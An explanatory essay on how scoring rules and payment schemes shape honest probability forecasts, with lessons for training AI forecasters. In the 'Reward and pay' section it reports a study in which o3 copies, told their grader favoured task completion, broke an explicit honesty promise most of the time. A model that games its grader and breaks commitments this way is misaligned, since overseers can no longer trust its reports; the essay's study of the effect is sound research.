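# How forecasters are paid, and what that implies for training AI to predict

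## What does it mean to pay for an honest forecast?

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number from 0% to 100%. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 20% chance that a company defaults within the year. Weather services publish such forecasts every day. Stock analysts, economists, betting tipsters and contest players make forecasts too, though often in words, and researchers now train language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to do the same. Nearly all of these forecasters get something in return. People may get money, a prize, readers or a promotion, and models get a numerical reward during training. Because these rewards depend on the forecast, they can also change it.

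The scoring of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century when Brier published *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He observed that a forecaster who is being scored may resort to "hedging" or "playing the system", because working out which forecast the score favours is often easier than analysing the weather. He wanted a scheme that would influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way". He doubted that one existed for forecasts in general, but he thought he had found one for forecasts stated as probabilities.

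Suppose a forecaster has studied the charts and believes that tomorrow has a 70% chance of rain. Whether she announces 70% depends on how she is rewarded or criticized. If her editor counts a hit whenever she puts rain above 50% and it rains, then forecasts of 51%, 70% and 100% count equally, and she may as well say 100% if viewers like a confident presenter. If her supervisor ignores good forecasts and complains about embarrassing ones, she can say 50%, which will never embarrass her much. A fixed salary gives her no reason to misstate her belief, but also no reason to study the charts. Strictly proper scoring rules are payment formulas that make 70% the only forecast that maximizes her expected pay.

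A forecaster's report is honest if the probability she states equals the probability she believes. If she believes 70% and says 90%, she is extremizing, which means reporting a probability closer to 0 or 1 than her belief. If she says 55%, she is shading to the middle.

A forecast can be honest in this sense and still be wrong. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three things people mean by a good forecast: consistency with the forecaster's own judgment, match with what happened (which he called quality), and value to the people who use it. If our forecaster sincerely believes the chance of rain is 70% on each of ten mornings, and says so, but it rains on only four, her forecasts were honest but poor. She could also be right every time but publish at noon, too late to help farmers who have already cut their hay.

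The buyer of a forecast sees the statement and the outcome, but not the forecaster's belief, and a single outcome is very little evidence of whether the forecast was good. A 70% chance of rain may have been the right forecast even if the day stays dry. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) likewise notes that a language model's forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate, and that about 30% of such events should fail to happen.

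### Calibration and discrimination

Once a forecaster has made many forecasts, the buyer can check their calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, if the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days, her forecasts are calibrated if it rains on seven of them. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. If she instead says 90% on each of the seven wet days and 20% on each of the three dry days, her forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly, but they are not calibrated, because it rained on all of the 90% days and none of the 20% days.

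*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows how much the two can differ. In its example, it rains on days 1, 3 and 5 of six, and the other days are dry. The last column of the table gives the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), averaged over the days. A lower score is better.

| Forecaster | On wet days | On dry days | Calibrated? | Separates wet from dry? | Brier score |
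|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | yes | perfectly | 0 |
| B | 50% | 50% | yes | not at all | 0.25 |
| C | 75% | 25% | no | perfectly | 0.0625 |

Forecaster B states the base rate, the overall frequency of rain, every day. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they can't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Forecaster C is miscalibrated but far more useful. The Brier score gives C the better (lower) score because it adds two parts, one for calibration errors and one for how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. B's score of 0.25 comes entirely from mixed outcomes, and C's score of 0.0625 comes entirely from calibration errors.

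Real records show the same thing. Brier printed ten rain forecasts from a stretch with three wet days. The forecasts scored 0.095, while someone with no skill who knew the frequency in advance and said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. (Brier's own figures are 0.19 and 0.42, because he added up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain".) In a longer series of 85 forecasts, he found that the forecaster could discriminate between wet and dry occasions but was poorly calibrated. Rain fell on only half of the occasions given a probability of 80% or more, but on just 7% of those given less than 20%. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026), a study of Italian league football, found the opposite in a base-rate forecast, which was close to perfectly calibrated but had almost no discriminating content. The study also found that betting-market prices and a statistical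 model were about equally well calibrated, but the market forecast better because its probabilities were sharper.

Paying for calibration alone would therefore be a mistake. In 1998, Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a procedure with no knowledge of weather can produce calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does. A buyer can also repair poor calibration. If rain has fallen on 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%, the buyer can read her next "70%" as 40%. Foster and Hart prove that this running correction, applied to any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, removes the calibration part of the Brier score in the long run. Relabelling doesn't help with forecaster B, who gives the same number every day and so provides no information about which days differ.

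A forecaster's honesty matters little if she has a long record on similar questions and exaggerates consistently, because a buyer can largely correct for the exaggeration. The correction fails for a new forecaster, a one-off question, or a forecaster whose distortion changes with the stakes. The buyer also can't tell from the record which forecasters are honest. C may sincerely believe 75% and 25%, or she may be certain every day and move her forecasts toward 50% to avoid ever looking foolish. B may know nothing, or she may have kept what she knows to herself.

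### Effort, honesty and selection

A buyer usually wants payment to do three things: get the forecaster to look for evidence, get her to report what she concludes, and show which forecasters to hire next time. A scheme can do one of these well and make another worse.

Even when a payment formula makes honesty the best policy, the size of the payment affects how much effort a forecaster makes. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers an expert who must forecast the flip of a coin of unknown bias and can pay to make test flips first. For example, suppose that every bias is equally likely beforehand, that the expert earns $100 minus $100 times her Brier score, and that she must decide in advance how many test flips to buy at 50 cents each. The first flip raises her expected pay by $2.78 and the fifth by about 40 cents, so she buys four. If the pay is multiplied by ten,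 she buys sixteen. She reports honestly in both cases, but her forecast is more accurate on average with sixteen flips.

The formula for the payment matters as well as its size. Neyman finds that formulas that all reward honesty differ in how strongly they reward precision. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that the two most popular formulas, the quadratic one behind the Brier score and the logarithmic one, are each the best at motivating research, but in different circumstances.

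Research on AI forecasters makes a similar distinction. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search dated news articles and then state probabilities. They split its shortfall into two parts. The information gap is the difference between the forecast the whole archive would support and the one the retrieved articles support. The reporting gap is the difference between the forecast the retrieved articles support and the one the model states. The information gap corresponds roughly to missing effort. The reporting gap corresponds more loosely to dishonesty, since bad reasoning from good evidence can also cause it.

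A forecaster's score depends on the questions as well as on her skill, so forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their scores by choosing easy ones. In a desert where rain falls one day in a hundred, a person who says 1% every morning has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, which is better than an expert in a changeable climate can expect. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, work out when a forecaster judged on her average Brier score should stay silent. If her average is 0.16, she should skip every question whose probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly. An honest answer to our 70% rain question has an expected score of 0.21, so she should expect it to worsen her average. Judging her on that average gives her no reason to lie about the questions she answers, but it discourages her from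 answering the uncertain ones, where a buyer has most to learn, and it makes someone who is good at choosing questions look like a good forecaster.

A prize for the best score gives a contestant reason to gamble on extreme probabilities. It also gives her reason to spend time guessing what her rivals will submit, so it can raise her total effort while lowering the effort she puts into the forecast. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) aims both to elicit honest reports and to award a prize to the most accurate forecaster, because the usual contest sacrifices honesty for selection.

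### Four bases of payment

A forecaster's pay can depend on her own score, her rank among other forecasters, the size of her audience, or the judgment of an employer or client. For most forecasters, it depends on more than one of these. A bank's analyst, for example, may have a salary, a bonus that depends on colleagues' opinions, and a place in a published ranking.

Paying forecasters by their own score is the simplest scheme to analyse, especially when the score comes from a proper scoring rule. The forecaster states a probability, and a formula sets the payment once it is known whether the event happened. Witkowski and colleagues write that such payments are rare outside experimental laboratories and that most real settings are competitions. The Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster" and paid their travel to a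 conference. Netflix offered $1,000,000 to the team whose algorithm best predicted how users would rate films. Organisers have sensible reasons to run competitions, since one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments, costs less to administer and sometimes avoids legal complications.

Forecasters who depend on an audience, such as tipsters with subscribers or pundits with viewers, benefit from accuracy only as far as the audience notices it. People often decide whether to stay without keeping any record of past forecasts, and they may pay or tune in well before the outcome is known.

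An employer or client who cares about accuracy may still distort a forecast by basing a decision on it. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses the case where a forecaster is rewarded for both accuracy and approval. Suppose a client wants to fund projects with at least a 60% chance of success, so he funds any project that the forecaster rates at 60% or higher. He docks her fee by $1,000 times the squared gap between her stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), and she gains $90 if he funds the project. Misstating her belief by 30 percentage points costs her $90 on average, so she earns more by reporting 60% whenever she believes the chance is between 30% and 60%.

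Lovén and Tarkoma's remedy is to raise the bar until exaggerating to reach it pays only for forecasters whose projects the client wants to fund. If the bar is 90%, a forecaster who believes 70% loses $40 in accuracy by claiming 90% but gains $90 in approval, so she claims it. A forecaster who believes 50% would lose $160 for the same $90, so she doesn't. The client funds exactly the projects he wanted to fund, but he does so based on false probabilities. The remedy also requires him to know what approval is worth to the forecaster, which real clients often don't. Even if he does know, a third party who reads her 90% as a forecast will be misled.

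### Reward and pay

Reinforcement learning (RL) resembles payment because, as OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* explains, it makes actions that lead to higher reward more probable and other actions less probable. If honest probabilities earn the most reward on average, they should become more common, as they would among people paid for them. But an employee adjusts because he has read the contract and wants the money, whereas training alters the model after it has answered, can reinforce only answers that the model happens to produce, and works whether or not the model understands the rule or wants anything. Sempere and Lawsen note the same difference from the human side when they write that platforms repurpose or incentivize their forecasters rather than train them from scratch. Some complications of paying people may therefore not apply to models. For example, *Proper and Optimal Scoring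 Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that a formula can make honesty best for a person indifferent to risk but fail for one who fears it, and a model need not fear losing money. Still, models can sometimes act like a worker who studies the pay scheme. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues grant that a model can earn high reward without representing reward at all. They then took copies of OpenAI's o3 model from an RL run without safety training and trained them on invented documents about what its grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards. A copy from late in the run broke an explicit promise of honesty to finish a task 87% of the time after learning that the grader favoured finishing, and 9% of the time after learning that it favoured honesty. For a copy from earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%.

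## Which payments make an honest probability the best answer?

An obvious way to pay the rain forecaster is to give her, in dollars, the probability she put on whatever happened. If she says 70%, she gets 70 cents when it rains and 30 cents when it stays dry. This rewards her for reporting a more extreme probability than she believes. If she believes 70% and says so, she earns 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 cents on average. If she says 100%, she earns a dollar with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, which averages 70 cents. Each percentage point she adds to her report earns her a cent more if it rains and a cent less if it stays dry. Since she thinks rain is more likely, she does best by reporting 100%.

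Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this kind of rule the linear score and warn against it despite its intuitive appeal. They find a similar fault in a model-selection criterion that adds a model's predicted variance to its squared error. A forecaster scored this way does best by claiming to have no uncertainty.

The forecaster believes the probability of rain is b and reports r. A scoring rule fixes two payments for each report, one for rain and one for no rain, so her expected pay is b times the first plus (1 − b) times the second. The rule is proper if, whatever b is, no report has higher expected pay than r = b. It is strictly proper if every other report has lower expected pay. The difference matters because a flat fee, which pays the same for every report, is proper, as Border points out in *Convexity and incentive design*.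 The editor's hit-counting is also proper but not strictly proper.

### Three rules that work

Under the Brier score, the forecaster loses (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it doesn't. Her expected loss is

L(r) = b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r².

The derivative with respect to r is −2b(1 − r) + 2(1 − b)r, which simplifies to 2(r − b). It is negative when she reports less than she believes and positive when she reports more, so the loss is smallest at r = b. Multiplying out the formula gives the same answer in a more useful form:

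L(r) = b(1 − b) + (r − b)².

The first part comes from the uncertainty of the weather, and she can't avoid it. The second part is the extra loss from misreporting her belief. If she believes the probability is 70%, she expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 70%, 0.25 by reporting 50% and 0.30 by reporting 100%.

Paying half a dollar minus the Brier score in dollars is exactly the same as paying the linear score, the rule that failed, and charging a fee that rises with confidence. For a reported probability r, the fee in dollars is half of r² + (1 − r)², which is 29 cents for a report of 70% and 50 cents for a report of 100%. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% earns 58 − 29 = 29 cents on average by reporting it honestly, and 70 − 50 = 20 cents by claiming certainty.

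Weather forecasters stated rough probabilities long before anyone had a rule for paying them. Border traces the practice to W. E. Cooke in Western Australia in 1905, and quotes an American critic who replied that the public wanted forecasts in "unequivocal terms". By 1950, a section of the US Weather Bureau had spent several months using Brier's score on experimental rain forecasts for six-hour periods. Brier attributed the early complaints partly to misunderstanding and partly to forecasters' disappointment at how seldom they could predict rain with confidence. He told them that a forecaster who gave only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself". He derived only a narrower result, that if a forecaster gives the same probability every time, the best one is the frequency with which the event occurs. Border finds Brier's argument for the general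 claim that honest probabilities score best hard to follow, and credits I. J. Good with proving that a different rule, the log score, is strictly proper.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a forecaster believes an event has probability b and reports r, the expected score is b ln r + (1 − b) ln(1 − r). Its derivative, b/r − (1 − b)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = b, where the expected score is highest.

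Instead of charging a fee, the spherical score corrects the linear score by dividing the probability given to what happened by √(r² + (1 − r)²). This is the length of an arrow with coordinates r and 1 − r, so only the arrow's direction affects the score. If we draw the forecaster's belief as an arrow in the same way, the expected score is the length of the belief arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is highest when they point the same way, which happens only when the report equals the belief.

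The table gives average scores for a forecaster who believes 70%. Higher is better in every row.

| Rule | Says 50% | Says 70% | Says 80% | Says 90% | Says 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Brier (negative) | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| Log | −0.693 | −0.611 | −0.639 | −0.765 | minus infinity |
| Spherical | 0.707 | 0.762 | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.700 |

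Even a strictly proper rule can fail if the buyer asks for the wrong kind of forecast. For a numerical quantity, a forecaster might draw a probability curve and receive the logarithm of its height at the true value. If the quantity can take only certain values, such as whole numbers, she can raise her score without limit by drawing ever taller, thinner spikes over those values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem emerged in a 2005 contest, the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge. It disappears if forecasters instead give a probability for each possible value.

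### Where proper rules come from

On a graph of expected pay against the forecaster's belief, b, each possible report is a straight line, running from its dry-day payment at b = 0 to its wet-day payment at b = 1. The rule is proper if the line for a report of 70% is at least as high as any other line at a belief of 70%, and likewise for every other belief. For any proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected pay therefore follows the upper edge of these lines. This edge is a curve, G(b), and it is convex (it never bends downward) because it is the upper edge of a set of straight lines.

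The construction also works in reverse. Take any smooth convex curve G, draw the tangent at the reported probability, and pay the tangent's height at 1 if it rains and its height at 0 if it doesn't:

pay if rain = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

pay if dry = G(r) − rG′(r).

If a forecaster believes b and reports r, her expected payment is the height at b of the tangent drawn at r. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so she can't expect more than the curve's height at b, which she gets by reporting b. Misreporting lowers her expected payment by the gap between the curve and the tangent at b. For example, the curve G(b) = −b(1 − b) gives the Brier score, which pays −(1 − r)² if the event happens and −r² if it doesn't. If she believes 50%, her expected payment is −0.25 when she reports 50% and −0.29 when she reports 70%, a difference of 0.04.

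McCarthy published a version of this result in 1956 but, according to Border, gave no proof. Hendrickson and Buehler generalized it in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971), and Leonard Savage made it part of a theory of subjective probability the same year. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 paper with the complete version, which covers forecasts of almost any kind of outcome.

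There are as many strictly proper rules as strictly convex curves, up to some technicalities. Neyman gives a recipe for building one that treats both outcomes alike. We choose any smoothly increasing payment for probabilities up to a half, and this determines the payments above a half. If we start with the linear payment, putting 70% on the right outcome pays 64 cents instead of 70, and putting 100% on it pays 69 cents instead of a dollar. A forecaster who believes 70% then averages about 54 cents for reporting 70% and 49 cents for reporting 100%.

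One way to choose among these rules is to ask who will use the forecasts. Suppose each user would lose a dollar if caught in the rain, and can avoid this by buying protection that costs q dollars. A user buys if the forecast is above q. If it rains and he didn't buy, he regrets 1 − q dollars, and if it stays dry and he did buy, he regrets q. Adding up the regrets of users whose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives half the Brier score. The log score corresponds to a crowd with many more users whose costs are near 0 or 1, such as a dam operator who would act on a one-in-a-thousand chance. In general, a proper score is a kind of average over yes-or-no decisions, a result Gneiting and Raftery credit to Mark Schervish.

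### Changes that keep or break the incentive

A buyer can multiply all payments by the same positive number, or add anything that the forecaster's report can't affect, and honesty will still be her best policy. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* states this for both fixed additions and ones that depend on the outcome. For example, the buyer could pay $100 minus $100 times the Brier score, plus $50 for turning up, plus $20 if it rains. If she believes the probability of rain is b, the rain bonus adds $20 times b to her expected pay, whatever she reports. The buyer can also subtract a rival's score, but paying her only if she beats the rival can give her a reason to misreport.

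A multiplier that depends on the outcome gives the forecaster a reason to misreport her belief. Suppose the buyer doubles the Brier penalty on wet days because those matter more to him. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% now gives wet days a weight of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 and dry days a weight of 0.3, so her best report is 1.4/1.7, or about 82%. The same happens under any strictly proper rule, because doubling the wet-day payments affects her choice in the same way as raising her belief to 82%.

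Such multipliers can be hard to spot. Meteorologists often report skill scores, which compare a forecaster's score with that of a reference forecast, such as the local frequency of rain. A common version is 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by the reference's. Suppose a forecaster is scored on a single day in a town where it rains on 20% of days. The reference forecast of 20% gets a Brier score of 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it doesn't, so dividing by it makes an error on a dry day count sixteen times as much as the same error on a wet one. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% gets the best expected skill score by reporting about 13%. The problem fades in long records, where the reference's average score hardly depends on any one day. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1973 proof by Murphy that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent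 forecasts grows.

The forecaster's circumstances can also act as a multiplier. A worker who is paid to estimate the chance that her factory will close may need money far more if it does. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her in that case and she believes the chance is 70%, she will again do best to report 82%, even though the buyer's formula is strictly proper. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) proposes a way to detect this by finding out which outcome would make extra money matter more to the person.

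Forgiving large losses also removes the incentive to be honest. Suppose the buyer pays $100 minus $200 times the Brier score, but never less than zero. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% and reports it earns $82 if it rains and $2 if it doesn't, or $58 on average. Reporting 100% earns $100 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, because the buyer forgives the $100 loss, so the average is $70. These averages are the same as for the linear score, but in dollars instead of cents. Anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not, but isn't certain, earns more on average by reporting 100%.

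Limiting which probabilities the forecaster may report is much safer than limiting her losses. If she must stay between 1% and 99%, honesty is still best for any belief in that range, and if her belief is more extreme, she does best to report the nearest limit. A buyer who uses the log score needs some limit like this, because a forecaster who reported a 0% chance of rain would owe an infinite amount if it rained.

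### How much does a small lie cost?

Under a strictly proper rule, an honest probability earns the most on average, but the margin can be tiny. If the buyer pays $100 minus $100 times the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 70% loses $1 on average by saying 80%, and 25 cents by saying 75%. Expected pay is a smooth curve that peaks at the honest report, so it is nearly flat around that point, and doubling the misstatement quadruples the loss.

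Forecasters can't easily learn from experience that honest reports earn more. When the chance of rain is 70%, a forecaster who says 80% earns $5 more than if she had said 70% if it rains, and $15 less if it doesn't. The honest report therefore earns $1 more on average, but by my calculation it takes about 340 such questions before that average lead is twice its standard error. Because the lead is so small, outside rewards such as an audience's liking for confident forecasts can easily outweigh the scoring rule on any one question.

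The log score penalizes misreporting more than the Brier score does, especially near 0 and 1. A forecaster who believes 70% but reports 80% loses an expected 0.028 points under the log score and 0.01 under the Brier score, about a threefold difference. If she believes that a dam has a 1% chance of failing but reports 0.1%, she loses an expected 0.014 points under the log score and only 0.00008 under the Brier score, a difference of more than 170 times. At $100 per point, that is $1.41 against less than a cent. A buyer who cares about rare disasters therefore has good reason to prefer the log score, while one who worries that a single careless report of zero will outweigh a long record has reason to prefer the Brier score.

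### Paying for effort

Suppose the forecaster starts at 50%, and an hour studying the charts would move her to either 30% or 70%, with equal chances. Her expected Brier loss is 0.25 without the hour and 0.21 with it. At $100 per point, the 0.04 improvement earns her $4, so she will study only if she values the hour at less than that. She can't earn the $4 by pretending to have studied, because saying 70% while believing 50% raises her expected loss to 0.29.

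The same convex curve that rewards honesty also rewards study. Study moves the forecaster's belief from 50% to either 30% or 70%, and a strictly convex curve is higher on average at those two points than at 50%. Every strictly proper rule therefore pays something for useful information, but the amount depends on the curve.

Economists have studied how to choose the curve since at least 1989, when Osband's *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* considered a forecaster who can buy precision at a constant price. The buyer of the forecast can check neither the price nor the precision, and wants to minimize the sum of his payments and his losses from bad forecasts. Osband found that when forecasters' ability is unknown, making them compete is usually worth much more than letting them sort themselves by their choice of contract. Clemen's *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* (2002)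 set out conditions under which a strictly proper rule leads an expert to gather the amount of information that is best for the buyer. The buyer needs to know a lot about the expert's costs to design such a contract, which Clemen took as an argument for keeping experts in-house instead of hiring consultants.

Rules can be compared directly using Neyman's coin-flipping expert, who pays for each test flip before forecasting. Doubling every payment would buy more flips under any rule, so Neyman first puts the rules on a common scale, where an expert who makes no flips earns zero and one who knows the coin's bias exactly earns 1 on average. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg then derived an index that ranks rules by the expert's remaining error when flips are cheap. The best rule depends on how much the buyer minds large errors. If he cares about the average error or the average squared error, a rule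 even harsher than the log score on confident mistakes comes close to the best. For the fourth power of the error, the log score comes close, and for the sixteenth, the quadratic rule behind the Brier score does. Larger powers give more weight to the worst errors, which tend to come from nearly fair coins because their flips are the noisiest, so the best rule shifts its rewards toward probabilities near one half.

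*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) identifies the proper rule that gives a forecaster the most reason to study at all when every payment must lie between 0 and 1. That rule has a V-shaped curve with its point at her starting belief. If she starts at 50%, it pays her $1 when she gave the actual outcome more than a 50% chance. Study raises her chance of being right from 50% to 70%, so it is worth 20 cents to her, against 4 cents under the quadratic rule with the same maximum payment. If she starts at 20%, the buyer can pay her $1 when she reports above 20% and the event happens, and 25 cents when she reports below 20% and it doesn't.

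However, these payments work like the editor's hit-counting. They give her five times as much reason to study but no reason to say 70% instead of 51%. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule fixes this. For example, a mixture of 90% V-shaped and 10% quadratic makes honesty strictly best and still pays 18.4 cents for the study. The buyer must also know what probability she starts with. For a buyer who doesn't, Li and colleagues prove that the quadratic rule's worst case is within a constant factor of the best that any single rule can guarantee, though the factor in their proof is 32.

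They asked because the standard rules had failed to motivate students who graded one another's work. Suppose a student grades ten parts of an assignment, and careful reading reveals the right mark for about one of them. Careful reading barely changes the student's own score if the teacher averages the scores for all ten parts, but changes it a great deal if the student can choose, after reading, which part to be scored on.

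The two lines of work disagree about how much the choice of rule matters. Li and colleagues object that when flips are nearly free, as in the theory of Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, the expert learns almost everything under any sensible rule. In Neyman's simulations, the ranking of the rules was qualitatively the same when flips cost more. For a buyer who wants to know whether a forecaster will open the file at all, the V-shaped result seems more relevant because it shows such a large gap between the rules.

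### When the buyer can't charge bad forecasters

Neyman's common scale pays an uninformed expert zero, so some forecasts must earn less than zero. Buyers usually can't collect money from forecasters. They can avoid negative payments by adding a constant, which keeps the rule proper, but then they pay people who know nothing. If the payment is $100 minus $100 times the Brier score, anyone can say 50% and collect $75 for certain. A forecaster who has studied the question and honestly says 30% or 70% averages $79. If a thousand people who know nothing sign up and say 50%, the buyer pays them $75,000.

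Subtracting $75 from every payment would solve this if the buyer could collect the losses. A person who says 50% would earn nothing, and an honest 70% would earn $16 if it rains and lose $24 if it doesn't, for an average gain of $4. But if the buyer forgives losses, the person with no knowledge can say 100% and collect $25 half the time. The forecaster who believes 70% also earns more by saying 100%, an average of $17.50 compared with $11.20 for saying 70%.

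No other formula avoids the problem. Suppose that payments are never negative, that no report ever has a higher expected payment than an honest one, and that a person who believes 50% expects to earn nothing by saying so. Then that person must also expect to earn nothing from any other report. A payment that is never negative and averages zero over two equally likely outcomes must be zero in both, so the scheme never pays anyone anything.

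The same reasoning gives the smallest amount the buyer must waste on people who haven't studied. A person who believes 50% could always copy the report of someone who believes 70%, and would then expect to earn half the sum of that report's wet-day and dry-day payments. An honest report must earn him at least that much, so the two payments add up to at most twice his expected pay. The forecaster who believes 70% gets the wet-day payment with probability 0.7, so she can expect at most 1.4 times his pay. The V-shaped rule reaches this limit. If the top payment is $100, she expects $70 and he expects $50. To reward study with an extra $20, the buyer therefore has to offer at least $50 to people who haven't studied.

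Buyers can reduce the waste by vetting forecasters before they start, dropping those with poor records, or asking for a deposit. With a $75 deposit, a person who knows nothing only gets his own money back. But the forecaster who believes 70% will now either gain $16 or lose $24, and if she dislikes risk, she may decline to take part or report a probability closer to 50%.

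## Do people paid by a proper scoring rule report honestly?

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, people earn the most on average by reporting the probability they believe. But they may care about more than average pay, and they may not realize that honesty maximizes it. Experimenters can test whether people report honestly by telling them the true probability of an event and seeing whether they repeat it when money depends on their answer.

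### Why a cautious forecaster shades to the middle

Suppose the buyer pays $100 minus $100 times the Brier score, and the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. If she reports 70%, she gets $91 if it rains and $51 if it doesn't. If she reports 65%, she gets $87.75 or $57.75. The lower report costs her 25 cents on average, but it narrows the gap between the two payments from $40 to $30. If she reports 50%, she gets $75 whatever happens. Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, treats this way of avoiding risk as the central problem with the quadratic rule.

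How far she moves depends on how much she dislikes risk. Economists describe this with a utility function, which gives how much each sum of money is worth to her. Suppose her utility is the square root of her pay, so that $25 is worth 5 and $100 is worth only 10. Her expected utility is then 0.7 times the square root of her rainy-day pay plus 0.3 times the square root of her dry-day pay.

| She says | Pay if rain | Pay if dry | Average pay | Expected utility |
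|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 | 8.660 |
| 60% | $84.00 | $64.00 | $78.00 | 8.816 |
| 65% | $87.75 | $57.75 | $78.75 | 8.837 |
| 70% | $91.00 | $51.00 | $79.00 | 8.820 |
| 80% | $96.00 | $36.00 | $78.00 | 8.659 |

Her best report is about 65%, lower than her true belief of 70%, for the same reason that outcome-dependent multipliers were harmful. Having forecast rain, she is richer when it rains, so an extra dollar is worth less to her then, about 0.81 times as much as on a dry day. She multiplies her true odds of 7 to 3 by 0.81 and reports the result, about 1.9 to 1. If she believed 90%, her best report would be about 83%.

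The example assumes that she judges the fee as if it were all the money she had. If she also has $10,000 in the bank and takes the square root of her total wealth, her best report is 69.96%. Ordinary risk aversion can therefore explain a lot of shading only if people judge small payments in isolation.

### Correcting the report, or paying in chances

*A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) proposes measuring each person's distortion and undoing it. The buyer first asks for reports on events with known probabilities, such as the roll of a die. If the forecaster says 65% when the chance is 70%, the buyer reads her later "65%" about rain as 70%. Unlike Foster and Hart's running correction, this one also works for a one-off question, such as whether snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861, an example from the study's instructions to participants.

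The correction needs many extra questions per person, and it assumes people distort their reports about snow in the same way as their reports about dice. It also fails for someone who says 50% whenever she believes anything between 40% and 60%, because the buyer can't tell which of those beliefs she holds.

The other repair is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, give the forecaster the prize if her error is smaller than a random number. With a prize of $8, it works like this:

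1. She reports a probability, say 70%.
2. The weather determines her squared error, which is 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't.
3. A computer draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. She wins $8 if the number is larger than her error, and nothing otherwise.

She therefore has a 91% chance of winning if it rains and a 51% chance if it doesn't. If she believes the chance of rain is 70%, her overall chance of winning is 0.7 × 91% + 0.3 × 51% = 79%. Reporting 65% would give her 78.75%, and reporting 50% would give her 75%. These numbers match the average payments in the table, but as percentages instead of dollars.

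If her overall chance of winning the $8 is P, her expected utility is P times the utility of $8 plus (1 − P) times the utility of nothing. This rises with P for anyone who prefers $8 to nothing, however much they dislike risk. Healy (2026), in the lecture notes *ExpEcon Methods*, traces the idea through Leonard Savage's 1971 paper to work by C. Smith in 1961.

In Hossain and Okui's experiments, reports were closer to the true probability under the lottery than under the quadratic rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, got the same result when each participant saw only one of the two rules. Many experimental economists soon came to prefer the lottery. But it still requires the forecaster to combine a chance that depends on rain with a chance that depends on a computer, or at least to trust someone who has done so.

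### Showing people the odds

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report more truthfully when they know the lottery's exact odds. About 60 undergraduates in Pittsburgh took part in each version of the experiment. In each of ten rounds, participants saw a red urn and a blue urn, learned the chance that the computer had picked the red one (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%), and then had to state that chance. Since the right answer was on the screen, Danz and colleagues counted any other number as a false report.

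In every version, participants were offered the same $8 lottery and were told that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. In the Information version, the screen showed the chance of winning under each colour as participants moved a slider. The Calculator version added a tool that combined the two chances into one. In the Description version, the random draw was explained in words, with no table of odds, and the No Information version left out the payment details.

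| Version | False reports, all rounds | False when the chance was 50% | False at other chances | False and shaded toward 50%, at other chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Description | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| No Information | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

So people who knew the odds lied about twice as often as people who didn't. Only 15% of participants in the Information version gave the right number in every round, against 50% in the No Information version. The average false report missed by about 17 percentage points, which is too far for most of them to have been misclicks.

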